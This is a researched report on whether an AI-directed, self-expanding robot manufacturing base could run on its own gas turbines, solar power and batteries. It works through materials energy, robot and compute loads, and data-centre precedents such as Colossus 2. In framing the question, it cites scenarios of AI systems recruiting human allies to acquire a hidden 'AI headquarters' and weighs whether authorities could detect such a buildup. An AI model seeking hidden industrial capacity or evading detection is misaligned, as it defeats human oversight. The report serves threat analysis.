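# Off-Grid Power for a Self-Expanding Robot Manufacturing Base

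## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

A self-expanding manufacturing base is a network of automated factories that puts much of its output into building more factories and robots. Nobody has built one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together the factories would be "collectively capable of self-replicating", so no single machine would need to copy itself. AI systems would direct the work, and robots would do the jobs that now need human hands.

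A self-expanding robot manufacturing base needs power for its furnaces, machine tools, robots and control computers, and it needs roughly twice as much each time it doubles in size. The question is whether such a base could run on its own gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, without a connection to the public grid.

This question matters partly for political reasons. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Industrial growth offers another path to power. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether a single company could come to own more physical capital than everyone else combined. In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of factories and equipment against the world's $400 trillion, and has to double its stock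 every month for nine months. He judged this plausible but unlikely, and later added that he now found it more plausible that physical capital would double fast enough. He also expected governments to have very strong national security reasons to intervene, so it matters whether they would see the buildup in time.

### Why a base might avoid the utility

A factory normally gets its electricity by applying to a utility. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) describes the application process as a mixture of technical studies, legal agreements and procedural requirements that determines which projects may connect and when. The core elements it lists include proof that the applicant controls the land, staged study fees, financial security and penalties for late withdrawal. The paper also calls for utilities and regional grid operators to share data and models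 of large users. An applicant can therefore fail, and even a successful one gives at least one outside party a detailed account of its site and demand.

Connecting to the grid can also be slow. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years to bring a data centre or other large facility online. A base that doubled every year would be 128 times its original size after seven years, so a connection sized for the original base would cover less than a hundredth of its needs. Regulators are trying to shorten the wait. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave six regional grid operators 60 days to show that their rules meet its criteria for speed and consumer protection. Quicker studies would reduce the delay, but the applicant would still need approval and leave records of the process.

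The worked example from here on is the reference base, which has an average load of 100 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts) and doubles every year unless stated otherwise. That load is a sixth of that of the largest data centre campuses that Skybox Datacenters, a Texas developer, is developing. It is well above the 20-megawatt threshold for a "large load" in the federal proceeding, and above the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas law. Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a law firm's survey of the industry, explains that large users in Texas must tell the grid operator about any on-site backup generation that could serve at least half their demand. The operator can then require them to run it or cut their load in an emergency.

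### The two opposing claims

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots could at first double in about a year, once AI can control machines as well as people control their own bodies. They base this on two rough calculations, one using the ratio of yearly output to capital in American manufacturing and the other using the time a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. They call the estimate tentative. The forum copy of *The industrial explosion* gives initial real-world doubling times of "a few years".

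Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar number from more detailed data. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Both estimates describe a whole economy, including its mines, mills and chip plants, and do not show that a private group could assemble one.

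Sceptics reply that energy would slow a buildup of this kind, or expose it. One reader made the argument about speed in a comment under *The industrial explosion*. The reader wrote that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and that this sets a "hard limit" on how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself, since it must also make the panels for its copy. The reader added that the factory needs storage, which takes more energy to make, because aluminium smelters and chip plants cannot tolerate long shutdowns, and expected a doubling to take years. Another reader answered that no physical law fixes a panel's energy payback time at a year, and pointed to duckweed, a plant that doubles far faster on sunlight. The first reader largely accepted this, and the two then disagreed only about how soon better panels could arrive.

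Binder's own results partly support the sceptics. He finds that, at today's production costs, an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck under current technology. The two camps therefore differ little on present-day solar equipment. They disagree more about future equipment, because Binder also sketches a light, short-lived solar system that could reproduce itself in weeks. Few people have checked work of this kind. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI could name only Binder's energy study as a public attempt to combine detailed engineering of a future technology with explicit assumptions about AI.

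A base's power supply is hard to hide because it either covers a great deal of land or burns fuel that somebody has to deliver. Peter Perri, a data centre investor whom Troutman interviewed, estimates that a 1-gigawatt gas plant needs about 40 acres and a gigawatt of solar about 5,000, or some 20 square kilometres. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, imagines in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could recruit human allies to acquire an "AI headquarters", a property with servers and factories. He argues that authorities could find the danger very hard to detect because the property would officially belong to people, and that a huge population of AIs might fit into a small space, potentially underground. Human ownership and a small floor area do help to hide computers, but they help less with the power supply, since an underground site cannot collect sunlight and has to bring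 in fuel or electricity.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about off-grid power for a self-expanding robot manufacturing base often mix three questions that need different evidence: whether the base can get enough power at all, how fast its power supply can grow, and whether outsiders can notice it.

A data centre that runs for years on its own turbines is good evidence that a large site can power itself at a fixed size, but poor evidence about growth, because another company made the turbines. The time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them affects how fast a base can grow, but hardly affects whether it can power itself. If that took four years, the base could still run its factories for decades, but it would expand slowly. A slow-growing base would not necessarily be hidden, since one that stayed at 100 megawatts might be easy to power and also easy to photograph.

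The commenter's "hard limit" applies to a closed base, which makes its own power equipment with its own energy. An open base buys panels, batteries, turbines or fuel produced with other people's energy. It can collect electricity from a bought panel the day it installs it, without having used any of its own energy to make the panel. An open base is limited by money and by what its suppliers can deliver, and every purchase leaves a record with the seller.

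Real cases would fall between the two. A small base would almost certainly start out open, because panels and turbines depend on long chains of other industries, and a 100-megawatt site could probably hold only a fraction of them. The base could become more closed as it grew, and the payback limit would then start to constrain it.

### Off-grid, behind-the-meter and captive power

Three terms for private electricity supply overlap, and people in the industry use them loosely. Off-grid means having no connection to a public electricity network. Behind-the-meter power is power that the user generates on its own site, on its side of any utility meter. Captive power comes from generation that one industrial user owns or that serves only that user. A user of behind-the-meter or captive power may also have a grid connection.

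| Arrangement | Off-grid | Behind-the-meter | Captive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that buys all its power from a utility | No | No | No |
| Steelworks with its own turbines on site and a grid connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre with a private line from a dedicated gas plant nearby, and no grid connection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Factory with its own turbines on site and no grid connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

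Owning generation is therefore different from being off-grid. The steelworks in the table can draw on the utility while it repairs a turbine, but an off-grid factory has to keep spare generators or stop work. The data centre is off-grid even if another company owns the gas plant.

The industry's figures show that large users are prepared to build their own generation on a great scale, but they are much weaker evidence that those users could manage permanently without the grid. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast of more than 40 gigawatts of data centres with behind-the-meter generation, and a count of 28 gigawatts of gas plants under development for that purpose. They add that many of the plants may never be completed or may seek a grid connection later. In Troutman's interviews, Haynes Strader of Skybox describes on-site gas as the primary power for newer projects, "with a hope to eventually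 interconnect to the grid", and some developers of nominally off-grid sites have considered keeping a limited connection for emergencies.

Off-grid refers only to electricity. A base that generates its own power from gas delivered by a public pipeline is off-grid in this sense, but it still depends on an outside gas supplier.

### Power, energy and growth

Power is the rate at which energy flows. Binder assumes in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that a robot draws 1 kilowatt of power, so it would use 24 kilowatt-hours of energy in a day of continuous work. Engineers often measure the energy needed to produce materials in megajoules; one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules.

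Rated power is the maximum output printed on a piece of equipment. Average power is the energy it delivers over a year divided by the length of the year. The capacity factor is average power divided by rated power, so a 100-megawatt solar farm that averages 25 megawatts has a capacity factor of 25 percent. Perri gives 20 to 35 percent as the best that wind and solar can do. His comparison of land areas shows how easily rated and average power are confused. A common rule of thumb is that a solar farm needs five acres per megawatt of rated power, or 5,000 acres for 1 gigawatt. But that farm would average only about 250 megawatts, so matching a 1-gigawatt gas plant that runs at full output nearly all year would take closer to 20,000 acres than 5,000.

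Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a thing, from raw material to installation. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* uses 76 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium. Figures like this usually count electricity as the energy in the fuel that a power station would burn to generate it, so they are larger than the energy that reaches the factory.

The energy payback time is how long a power system must run to deliver as much energy as went into making it. In Binder's illustration, a panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. For silicon panels at large solar farms, it is about a year. Many published studies count the fuel a panel saves at a power station instead of the electricity it delivers. If the station turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, the 10 megajoules in Binder's example count as 25, and the payback time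 drops from ten days to four. For a base that runs on its own electricity, the relevant output is the electricity delivered.

The growth rate is the continuous rate of exponential growth per year, and the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by that rate. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a base doubles in a little over ten months. The reference base doubles every year, so its growth rate is 0.693. Its size grows by 100 percent over the year rather than 69 percent because new factories start adding to the growth before the year ends.

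Lag is the time between spending energy on a piece of equipment and when it starts producing. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder takes as about the best current practice for a large plant. Builders commit materials gradually, so in a six-month project the average piece of capital is idle for about three months. The reference base would have to grow by about 19 percent over those three months to stay on schedule.

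## How much energy a growing factory network uses

A self-expanding base uses energy to build new machines and to run existing ones. Most of the energy needed to make heavy equipment, such as presses and cranes, goes into producing its materials, so an estimate of demand has to start with the energy it takes to produce a kilogram of metal or plastic.

### Energy in the materials

Steel is the main material in most heavy machinery. Making it took a world average of 20.95 megajoules per kilogram in 2024 and 21.3 in 2023, according to *Sustainability Indicators 2025* from worldsteel, the steel industry's trade association. These averages cover steel made from both iron ore and scrap. Ore takes more energy because a furnace has to remove its oxygen to produce metal. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel* gives about 24.2 megajoules per kilogram in 2023 for the blast-furnace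 route, which supplies 72 percent of the world's steel. Together, the 2023 figures imply an average of about 14 megajoules per kilogram for all other steel, much of it melted scrap.

Aluminium from ore needs about three times as much energy as steel from ore. The World Economic Forum puts it at around 70 megajoules per kilogram, close to Binder's 76, and recycled aluminium at 5 percent of that. Much of the energy is electricity for smelters, which pass a current through molten salt to separate the aluminium from oxygen. AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium* puts the electricity used by the world's smelters at up to 950 terawatt-hours a year, and SMM's *H1 2025* reports production of 36.5 million tonnes of new aluminium in the first half of 2025. If the second half matched the first, smelting took about 13 kilowatt-hours, or 47 megajoules, per kilogram. A power station that turns 40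 percent of its heat into electricity would burn 117 megajoules of fuel to supply that, so the Forum must be counting the electricity delivered to smelters rather than the fuel burned to generate it.

Binder uses 37 megajoules per kilogram for copper and 28 for common plastics such as polyethylene. Many published figures for plastics are more than twice as high because they also count the fuel value of the oil or gas that becomes the plastic. He uses 66 for the silicon switches in power converters. Computer chips and circuit boards take far more energy per kilogram to make because a chip plant puts a few grams of silicon through hundreds of steps.

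| Material | Energy today (MJ/kg) | Theoretical minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 24 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium from ore | 70–76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon power switches | 66 | 8 |

### Why metals leave little room for savings

The minimum in the table is the Gibbs free energy of production, the least energy that any process could use to turn the raw material into the product. For iron and aluminium, it is mostly the energy needed to separate the metal from the oxygen in its ore, which better engineering cannot reduce. An aluminium smelter uses 47 megajoules of electricity per kilogram, only 1.6 times the minimum.

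Average blast-furnace steel takes 24 megajoules, nearly four times the minimum, but that average includes old plants and the heat they lose. Binder cites a benchmark study in which the best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the minimum, and he adds that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, which a fast-growing base would also have to build.

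The history of steel fits this. According to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, the industry used about 50 megajoules per kilogram of steel in the 1960s and has since cut that by 58 percent. It had made that saving by 2007, when the average was 20.1. The average dipped to 19.5 in 2018 and is now slightly higher than in 2007. It also depends on the share of scrap, so it is an imperfect measure of how efficient the plants are, but it shows no sign of another large saving.

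The theoretical minimum energy for extracting copper is below zero, because its usual ores contain sulphur, which releases more heat when it burns than separating the metal requires. In practice, the energy goes mainly into digging and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. The energy used per tonne will tend to rise as miners move to poorer deposits.

An AI-run base is therefore unlikely to make its steel and aluminium with a small fraction of the energy used today. It could save more energy by designing lighter machines or melting scrap.

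### The energy to make a robot

Researchers have measured machinery much less thoroughly than buildings or vehicles. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, in *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery*, estimate that machines and equipment use a third of all metals, and call them the least researched major part of material use. Robots have been studied even less. *Exploring the nonlinear relationship between robotics manufacturing and urban carbon emissions* finds that existing research mostly examines the effects of using robots and largely overlooks the effects of making them.

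Schneider Electric's *Product Environmental Profile* (2023) covers its Lexium Cobot, a robot arm with six joints that weighs about 12 kilograms without packaging. Making one takes 2,640 megajoules, or 220 megajoules per kilogram, counting electricity as the fuel used to generate it. Using the material figures above, the arm's aluminium, steel and copper account for only about 600 megajoules, or somewhat more because much of the steel is stainless. The circuit boards weigh 406 grams, so they would have to take about 5,000 megajoules per kilogram to account for all the remaining energy. The true figure must be lower because machining and assembly also use energy, but electronics probably account for a large part of the total.

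A car is a useful comparison because Binder expects robot bodies to need similar parts. An illustrative 1,500-kilogram car contains 1,000 kilograms of steel, 250 of plastic and rubber, 150 of aluminium and 25 of copper. Producing its materials would take about 43,000 megajoules, or 28 megajoules per kilogram, excluding the energy to press, paint and assemble them. The robot arm needs nearly eight times as much energy per kilogram.

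Most of a base's equipment would be heavier and simpler than a robot arm. *The life cycle climate impacts of industry-specific machinery technologies* (Arias-Castillo and Viere, 2026) compiles 86 assessments of industrial machines. It reports greenhouse gas emissions instead of energy, but the Schneider arm provides a rough conversion, since making it releases 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, or one kilogram for every 13 megajoules used. At that rate, the median metal-forming machine would take about 37 megajoules per kilogram to make, and the median mining or construction machine about 59. The median for the mixed group that includes industrial robots would be about 180. The conversion depends on which fuels the manufacturers burned, and the results may be low because several of the original studies simplified or left out assembly. A round figure of 60 megajoules per kilogram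 is reasonable for a base made up mostly of heavy machinery, but too low for one full of electronics.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a humanoid robot. The EngineAI PM01, a commercial model tested in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), is 1.38 metres tall and weighs 42 kilograms with its battery. If making one took as much energy per kilogram as making the Schneider arm, it would take about 9,200 megajoules, or about a fifth of the energy needed to produce the materials in the illustrative car.

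### The energy to run one

The Schneider arm draws 150 watts, and the company assumes it works 60 percent of the time. Kurdve and Elvin (2026), in *Green design opportunities in three robot cell investment case studies*, describe a larger robot that paints vehicle parts, draws 500 watts and cannot be switched off. Humanoids also spend energy on balance and posture, even when idle (*Humanoid Factors*, 2026). Binder's assumption of 1 kilowatt per robot is therefore fairly cautious for the robot itself.

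The equipment around a robot can use more energy than the robot itself. At the paint cell that Kurdve and Elvin studied, the owners saved 28 megawatt-hours a year, mainly by improving the vacuum and paint systems and reducing energy use during stoppages. The robot uses only about 4.4 megawatt-hours a year. Binder's model includes such equipment in each industry's ordinary energy use and adds the robots' energy use separately.

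A humanoid that runs at 1 kilowatt uses 86 megajoules of electricity a day, which takes about 216 megajoules of fuel at a power station. Counted the same way, it would use as much energy in six weeks of continuous work as it took to make. The Schneider arm, which draws less power and works shorter hours, takes about four months to do so. Running the arm for its assumed ten-year life takes 97 percent of the total energy, and making it takes the other 3 percent. ABB, a large robot maker, likewise found that the electricity used to run its robots causes more than 70 percent of their carbon footprint, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *ABB Robotics leads global effort to standardize measurement*.

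These lifetime comparisons understate the share of energy that goes into making robots when a base is growing fast. The average machine in the reference base is less than 18 months old, and at any moment the base is adding robots at a rate of 69 percent of its stock per year. If all its robots were Schneider arms, making new ones would take about 19 percent of the energy it used on robots, instead of the lifetime figure of 3 percent, though running the robots would still take most of it.

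Robots also need computers to control them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows 12 kilowatts for a server with eight AI chips, which performs about 30 petaflops (30 million billion calculations a second). He estimates that roughly one petaflop is enough to match a human brain. At that rate per robot, one server could control 30 robots, using 0.4 kilowatts for each. This estimate is very uncertain because the range he quotes for the brain spans a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed ten petaflops, its computing would draw 4 kilowatts, four times as much as its body, and computing could become the largest load in the base.

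### The reference base in megawatts

At a steady 100 megawatts, the reference base would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If it used all of that to make new machinery at 60 megajoules per kilogram, it could make about 53,000 tonnes a year. The 60-megajoule figure includes the energy that furnaces and machine tools use to make the machinery, but it leaves out the robots and computers that would replace the human workers.

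Suppose the base has 100 megawatts of power and 20,000 humanoids. The humanoids draw 20 megawatts, and the servers that control them draw another 8 at Binder's central estimate. To double every year, the base at that size must add robots at a rate of about 14,000 a year, which takes 4 megawatts more. The remaining 68 megawatts is enough to make about 36,000 tonnes of other machinery a year. At that rate, the base can double every year only if its existing machinery weighs no more than about 50,000 tonnes. If the machinery weighs 100,000 tonnes, doubling takes nearly two years. A base with enough power to run may therefore have too little to grow quickly, and using lighter machinery can help as much as building a bigger power plant.

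A car plant that makes 300,000 cars a year and uses about 2.5 megawatt-hours of electricity and heat per car, a round figure for a modern factory, would average 86 megawatts. The reference base starts at only slightly more than that. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year at 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram needs about 740 megawatts. Skybox's largest data centre campuses need about 600 megawatts.

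| Time | Average load (MW) | Electricity per year (TWh) | Machinery if nothing else drew power (tonnes per year) | Comparable site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0.9 | 53,000 | Large car plant |
| 1 year | 200 | 1.8 | 105,000 | |
| 2 years | 400 | 3.5 | 210,000 | |
| 3 years | 800 | 7.0 | 420,000 | Large smelter, or a data centre campus bigger than Skybox's |
| 4 years | 1,600 | 14.0 | 840,000 | Two large smelters |
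| 5 years | 3,200 | 28.0 | 1,680,000 | Four large smelters |

Companies already supply single sites with as much power as the base would need in its third year. By the end of its fifth year, the base would use about 3 percent as much electricity as all the world's aluminium smelters combined. It would have to add 3,200 megawatts the following year, which no ordinary factory has to do.

### Loads that need steady power and loads that can stop

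Solar power stops at night and any generator can fail, so planners need to know which of the base's processes can be interrupted. Aluminium smelting is the hardest to interrupt because a smelting cell holds molten salt at about 960 degrees Celsius, and the current that separates the metal also keeps the salt liquid. If the power is off for several hours, the salt freezes and the cell's lining may crack as it cools. Operators can turn the current down for a while, but they cannot switch the cells off every evening. A base that made 10,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would need about 15 megawatts for smelting, day and night.

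Other hot processes have similar limits. Blast furnaces run continuously for years, and glass furnaces and kilns have brick linings that crack if they heat and cool too often. worldsteel says steelmakers are slow to switch to low-carbon electricity partly because they rely on continuous high-temperature processes. Chip plants also need constant power, because their clean rooms must keep air, temperature and humidity steady, and an interruption can ruin the wafers in progress.

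An electric arc furnace is more flexible, because it melts steel in batches of about an hour and can wait between them. Machine tools, presses and assembly robots can stop at almost any time, and computers can pause work that is not urgent. Some kinds of electrolysis, such as making hydrogen from water, can vary with the sunlight. Copper refining is less suitable. Binder allows about a week for it because a stronger current would spoil the deposit. A plant that stopped every night would therefore need roughly twice as many tanks for the same output.

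Stopping at night reduces the need for batteries, but it leaves expensive machinery idle, which slows growth. In Binder's central case, an economy that staffs its plants around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, doubles in 0.88 years, compared with 1.2 years for one that keeps today's working hours. Working only in daylight would probably slow a base's growth at least as much, and the base would still need some power at night because the paint robot and other machines draw electricity even when idle.

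### Starting from ore or from bought parts

The share of this energy that the base must supply depends on what it buys. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that manufacturing processes differ widely in energy use, depending on whether they heat, melt or chemically change the material, or only bend and cut it. The processes that turn ore into metal involve the most heating and chemical change, and a base that bought finished parts would skip nearly all of them.

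The car plant uses 2.5 megawatt-hours to build a 1,500-kilogram car, or about 6 megajoules per kilogram, a tenth of the 60 assumed for machinery made from ore. If assembling machinery took as little energy as assembling cars, a base with 100 megawatts could assemble about 530,000 tonnes of it a year instead of 53,000. Equivalently, a base producing 53,000 tonnes a year would need 10 megawatts instead of 100, and only about 320 megawatts after five doublings. However, its suppliers would use the rest of the energy at their own sites, and a base using 100 megawatts for assembly would have to buy and receive more than a thousand tonnes of parts a day.

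A base that starts from ore also needs more than electricity. According to worldsteel, blast furnaces get 70 to 80 percent of their energy from coal and 10 to 15 percent from electricity. The coal also removes the oxygen from the ore. Another method removes the oxygen with natural gas and melts the iron in an electric arc furnace, but gas still supplies 40 to 60 percent of its energy. To make new steel from solar power alone, the base would have to produce hydrogen to remove the oxygen, or separate the iron by electrolysis. Steelmakers are only beginning to build plants that use hydrogen.

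Buying scrap, a middle course, would cut the energy for aluminium by about 95 percent. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) reports a similar drop of 90 to 95 percent in carbon dioxide emissions. But the base could not rely on its own scrap. If its machines lasted five years and its output doubled every year, the machines it scrapped would contain only about 1/32 of the metal it needed for new ones. Almost all the rest would have to come from ore or bought scrap.

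## Gas turbines and engines on site

The reference base needs 100 megawatts at the start, part of it around the clock for smelters and furnaces. Data centre developers with similar needs mostly choose natural gas. According to S&P Global, gas would fuel more than 80 percent of the on-site generation they have announced in North America. One project manager interviewed by Troutman said developers choose gas for speed, because the fuel is plentiful and they can install gas generators quickly while they wait for other sources.

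### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive both the compressor and a generator. The exhaust leaves at around 500 degrees Celsius. A combined-cycle plant uses this heat to boil water for a second turbine driven by steam, which raises the efficiency from about 40 percent to about 60 percent. The heavy-duty turbines in such plants produce roughly 400 megawatts each, according to the industry analysis *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). One of them would produce four times as much power as the reference base needs.

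An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine repackaged to drive a generator. Chaaban, Hart and De Simone's *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, a white paper from the manufacturer GE Vernova, puts their efficiency at 38 to 42 percent and says some models can start from cold in five minutes. Efficiency drops when turbines start and stop often. The paper models a site that uses them to back up wind and solar power, where they start 379 times a year and average 33 percent efficiency.

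Piston engines burn gas in cylinders and turn a generator through a crankshaft. They are smaller than turbines and respond faster. *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas's survey of data centres that build their own power, reports that Caterpillar's engines start in under 10 seconds. They can also restart a site after a total power loss without extra equipment, which matters off-grid because there is no outside supply to draw on.

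Fuel cells generate electricity directly from the gas, without burning it. Oxygen passes through a hot ceramic layer and reacts with the gas, producing an electric current. Fuel cells are efficient and emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, but they respond slowly to sudden changes in load. Developers therefore pair them with supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it almost instantly.

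| Machine | Output per unit (MW) | Typical efficiency | Typical start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | about 400 | 40%, or 60% in a combined cycle | Half an hour to several hours |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 | 38–42% | 5–10 minutes |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 | 45–50% | A few minutes |
| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 | 40–45% | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Solid-oxide fuel cell | Below 1 per module | 50–60% | Many hours from cold |

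### Spare units and stability

The number of spare generators an off-grid base needs depends on the size of each generator. Suppose the reference base uses 30-megawatt turbines, each available 95 percent of the time and failing independently of the others. It needs four running to supply 100 megawatts.

| Turbines installed | Total capacity (MW) | Hours a year below 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 1,600 |
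| 5 | 150 | 200 |
| 6 | 180 | 20 |
| 7 | 210 | 2 |

Small engines need far less spare capacity. If 4-megawatt engines were equally reliable, 32 of them, or 128 megawatts, would fall short for only about an hour a year. Chaaban and colleagues say aeroderivatives may need as little as 5 to 10 percent extra capacity to reach 99.999 percent availability, but that is plausible only at a large site where dozens of turbines share the spares. A young base with fewer turbines would need proportionally more.

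A base could probably accept more interruptions than a data centre that serves customers. With six turbines, three would still be running for nearly all of the 20 hours of shortfall. They would supply 90 megawatts, more than enough to keep the smelting cells molten while some machine tools stood idle. The calculation does not cover a failure that stops every turbine at once, such as a loss of gas pressure, so the base would also need stored fuel.

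An off-grid plant must also keep its own electricity stable. The heavy spinning parts of turbines and engines resist sudden changes in frequency. These machines can also push five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, which lets a breaker detect the fault and cut it off. Holbrook and colleagues put the figure at only 1.2 to 2 times for batteries and fuel cells, whose electronics limit the current.

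Rapid swings in demand can wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. At Colossus 1, the AI company xAI's first large data centre, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb the swings. A base with many AI servers could have the same problem, and arc furnaces also draw power erratically.

Running all year also wears out engines. Caterpillar schedules work on the top of the engine after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 8,000 hours a year, the top of the engine needs work every two and a half years and the major overhaul is due every ten. A base that doubled every year would have mostly young engines, but it would still need a steady supply of parts.

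### What the AI data centres have built

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI, started the move to on-site gas. Utilities had told the company that power for Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, would take years. Mobile gas generators arrived in June 2024 and the first computers were running in September, a timeline that Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts at about four months. The site later had as many as 35 turbines. It did not stay off-grid, however. By May 2025 it was drawing 150 megawatts from the utility, and Cleanview, an energy data firm, believes that it now has 300, with another 198 megawatts of turbines on site.

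Colossus 2 is a better test. Its computers are in Memphis, and its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images and company filings to date the start of land clearing to February 2025. By October the first cluster was running, with 239 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That figure reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June. Cleanview found that the site had no utility power in May 2026, when it had about 59 turbines with a combined 1.3 gigawatts. xAI said at the time that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July the plant had 69 temporary turbines and about 1.775 gigawatts.

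The computing load at Colossus 2 therefore doubled about every four months between October and June, three times as often as the reference base's does. This is strong evidence that an open base could add gas power fast enough, at least up to about a gigawatt. But xAI did not make its own turbines. It rented many of them, and SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

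The speed also depended on temporary equipment. Mississippi allowed turbines on trailers to run for up to a year without an air permit, which removed one source of delay. In July 2026 the company agreed to remove all 69 turbines as it brings a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant into service (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). By November it had installed eight refurbished jet engines, according to *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026). It has also asked the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to supply the campus directly (Hardiman, *SpaceXAI asks for more power*). The documented period without utility power lasted from October 2025 to May 2026, so even Colossus 2 does not yet show that a site this large can run without the grid for years.

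Crusoe is developing the Stargate Abilene data centre in Texas for OpenAI. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* found that Crusoe took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026, to build 360 megawatts of on-site gas turbines. The site always had access to the Texas grid, so the first 200-megawatt phase of the data centre could open in September 2025, before the turbines were finished. The comparison with Southaven suggests that a large gas plant takes months to a little over a year to build once the machines are available.

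Some newer sites plan to run without the grid for longer. Meta's two 200-megawatt Socrates plants in Ohio have no grid connection, and Thomas expected them to enter service by the third quarter of 2026. In El Paso, 813 small engines will supply 366 megawatts to another Meta data centre, which will be entirely off-grid for its first five years. The largest such site close to starting in September 2026 was OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. This campus is the closest match so far to the reference base in its fifth year.

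| Site | On-site gas | Time to build | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 198 MW now | 4 months to first power | 300 MW, added later |
| Colossus 2 | 1,775 MW in July 2026 | 8 months to first power | None in May 2026; since requested |
| Stargate Abilene | 360 MW in January 2026 | 13 months for the gas plant | Yes, from the start |
| Meta El Paso | 366 MW planned | Not yet running in mid-2026 | None for the first five years |

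Far more on-site generation is planned than is running. In mid-2026, Thomas counted 59 American data centres with plans for about 90 gigawatts of it. Only four had any in operation, totalling 2 gigawatts, and xAI owned three quarters of that. Another 36 percent of the planned capacity had permits, and 60 percent was only announced or in early planning.

| Count | Planned (GW) | Of which under construction (GW) | Operating (GW) |
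|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026, worldwide | 114 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Thomas, mid-2026, United States | about 90 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Martos, August 2026, United States | 189 | 16.9 | Not given |

The BloombergNEF figures come from Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and the highest count comes from Martos (2026), an analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor. The definitions differ. Martos includes any gas plant built mainly to serve data centres, while Thomas used satellite images to check whether work on the generators had begun. Firm orders are a better guide than announcements, and Holbrook and colleagues track 75 gigawatts of them. In HumanProgress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects*, Thomas estimates that only about 30 percent of proposed American gas projects have reached operation, so announced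 capacity may overstate what will be built. Both Thomas and Holbrook's team expected about 3 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026.

### Fuel for 100 megawatts and for 3,200

At 40 percent efficiency, a 100-megawatt load needs 250 megawatts of heat, or 21.6 million megajoules a day. A cubic metre of natural gas holds about 38 megajoules, so the base would burn about 0.57 million cubic metres a day. After five doublings, at 3,200 megawatts, it would burn about 18 million. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a Texas campus, which Holbrook and colleagues say is enough for about 750 megawatts of engines. That is also about 0.57 million cubic metres a day for each 100 megawatts.

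A pipeline can carry this much gas if one is nearby and has spare capacity. Energy Transfer is building a line in Louisiana for gas plants that will supply a Meta data centre through the grid. The line is 13 miles long and 36 inches in diameter, and can carry 28 million cubic metres a day. The reference base would need about two thirds of that after five years.

The base could outgrow a pipeline before it is built. The Louisiana project should take 19 months from its federal filing to its first gas, and the reference base would triple in size in that time. The base would have to reserve pipeline capacity for three times its load at filing, or keep applying for more. Delays are also common. A pipeline for an Oracle campus in New Mexico was due in August 2026, but its route had not been approved by then.

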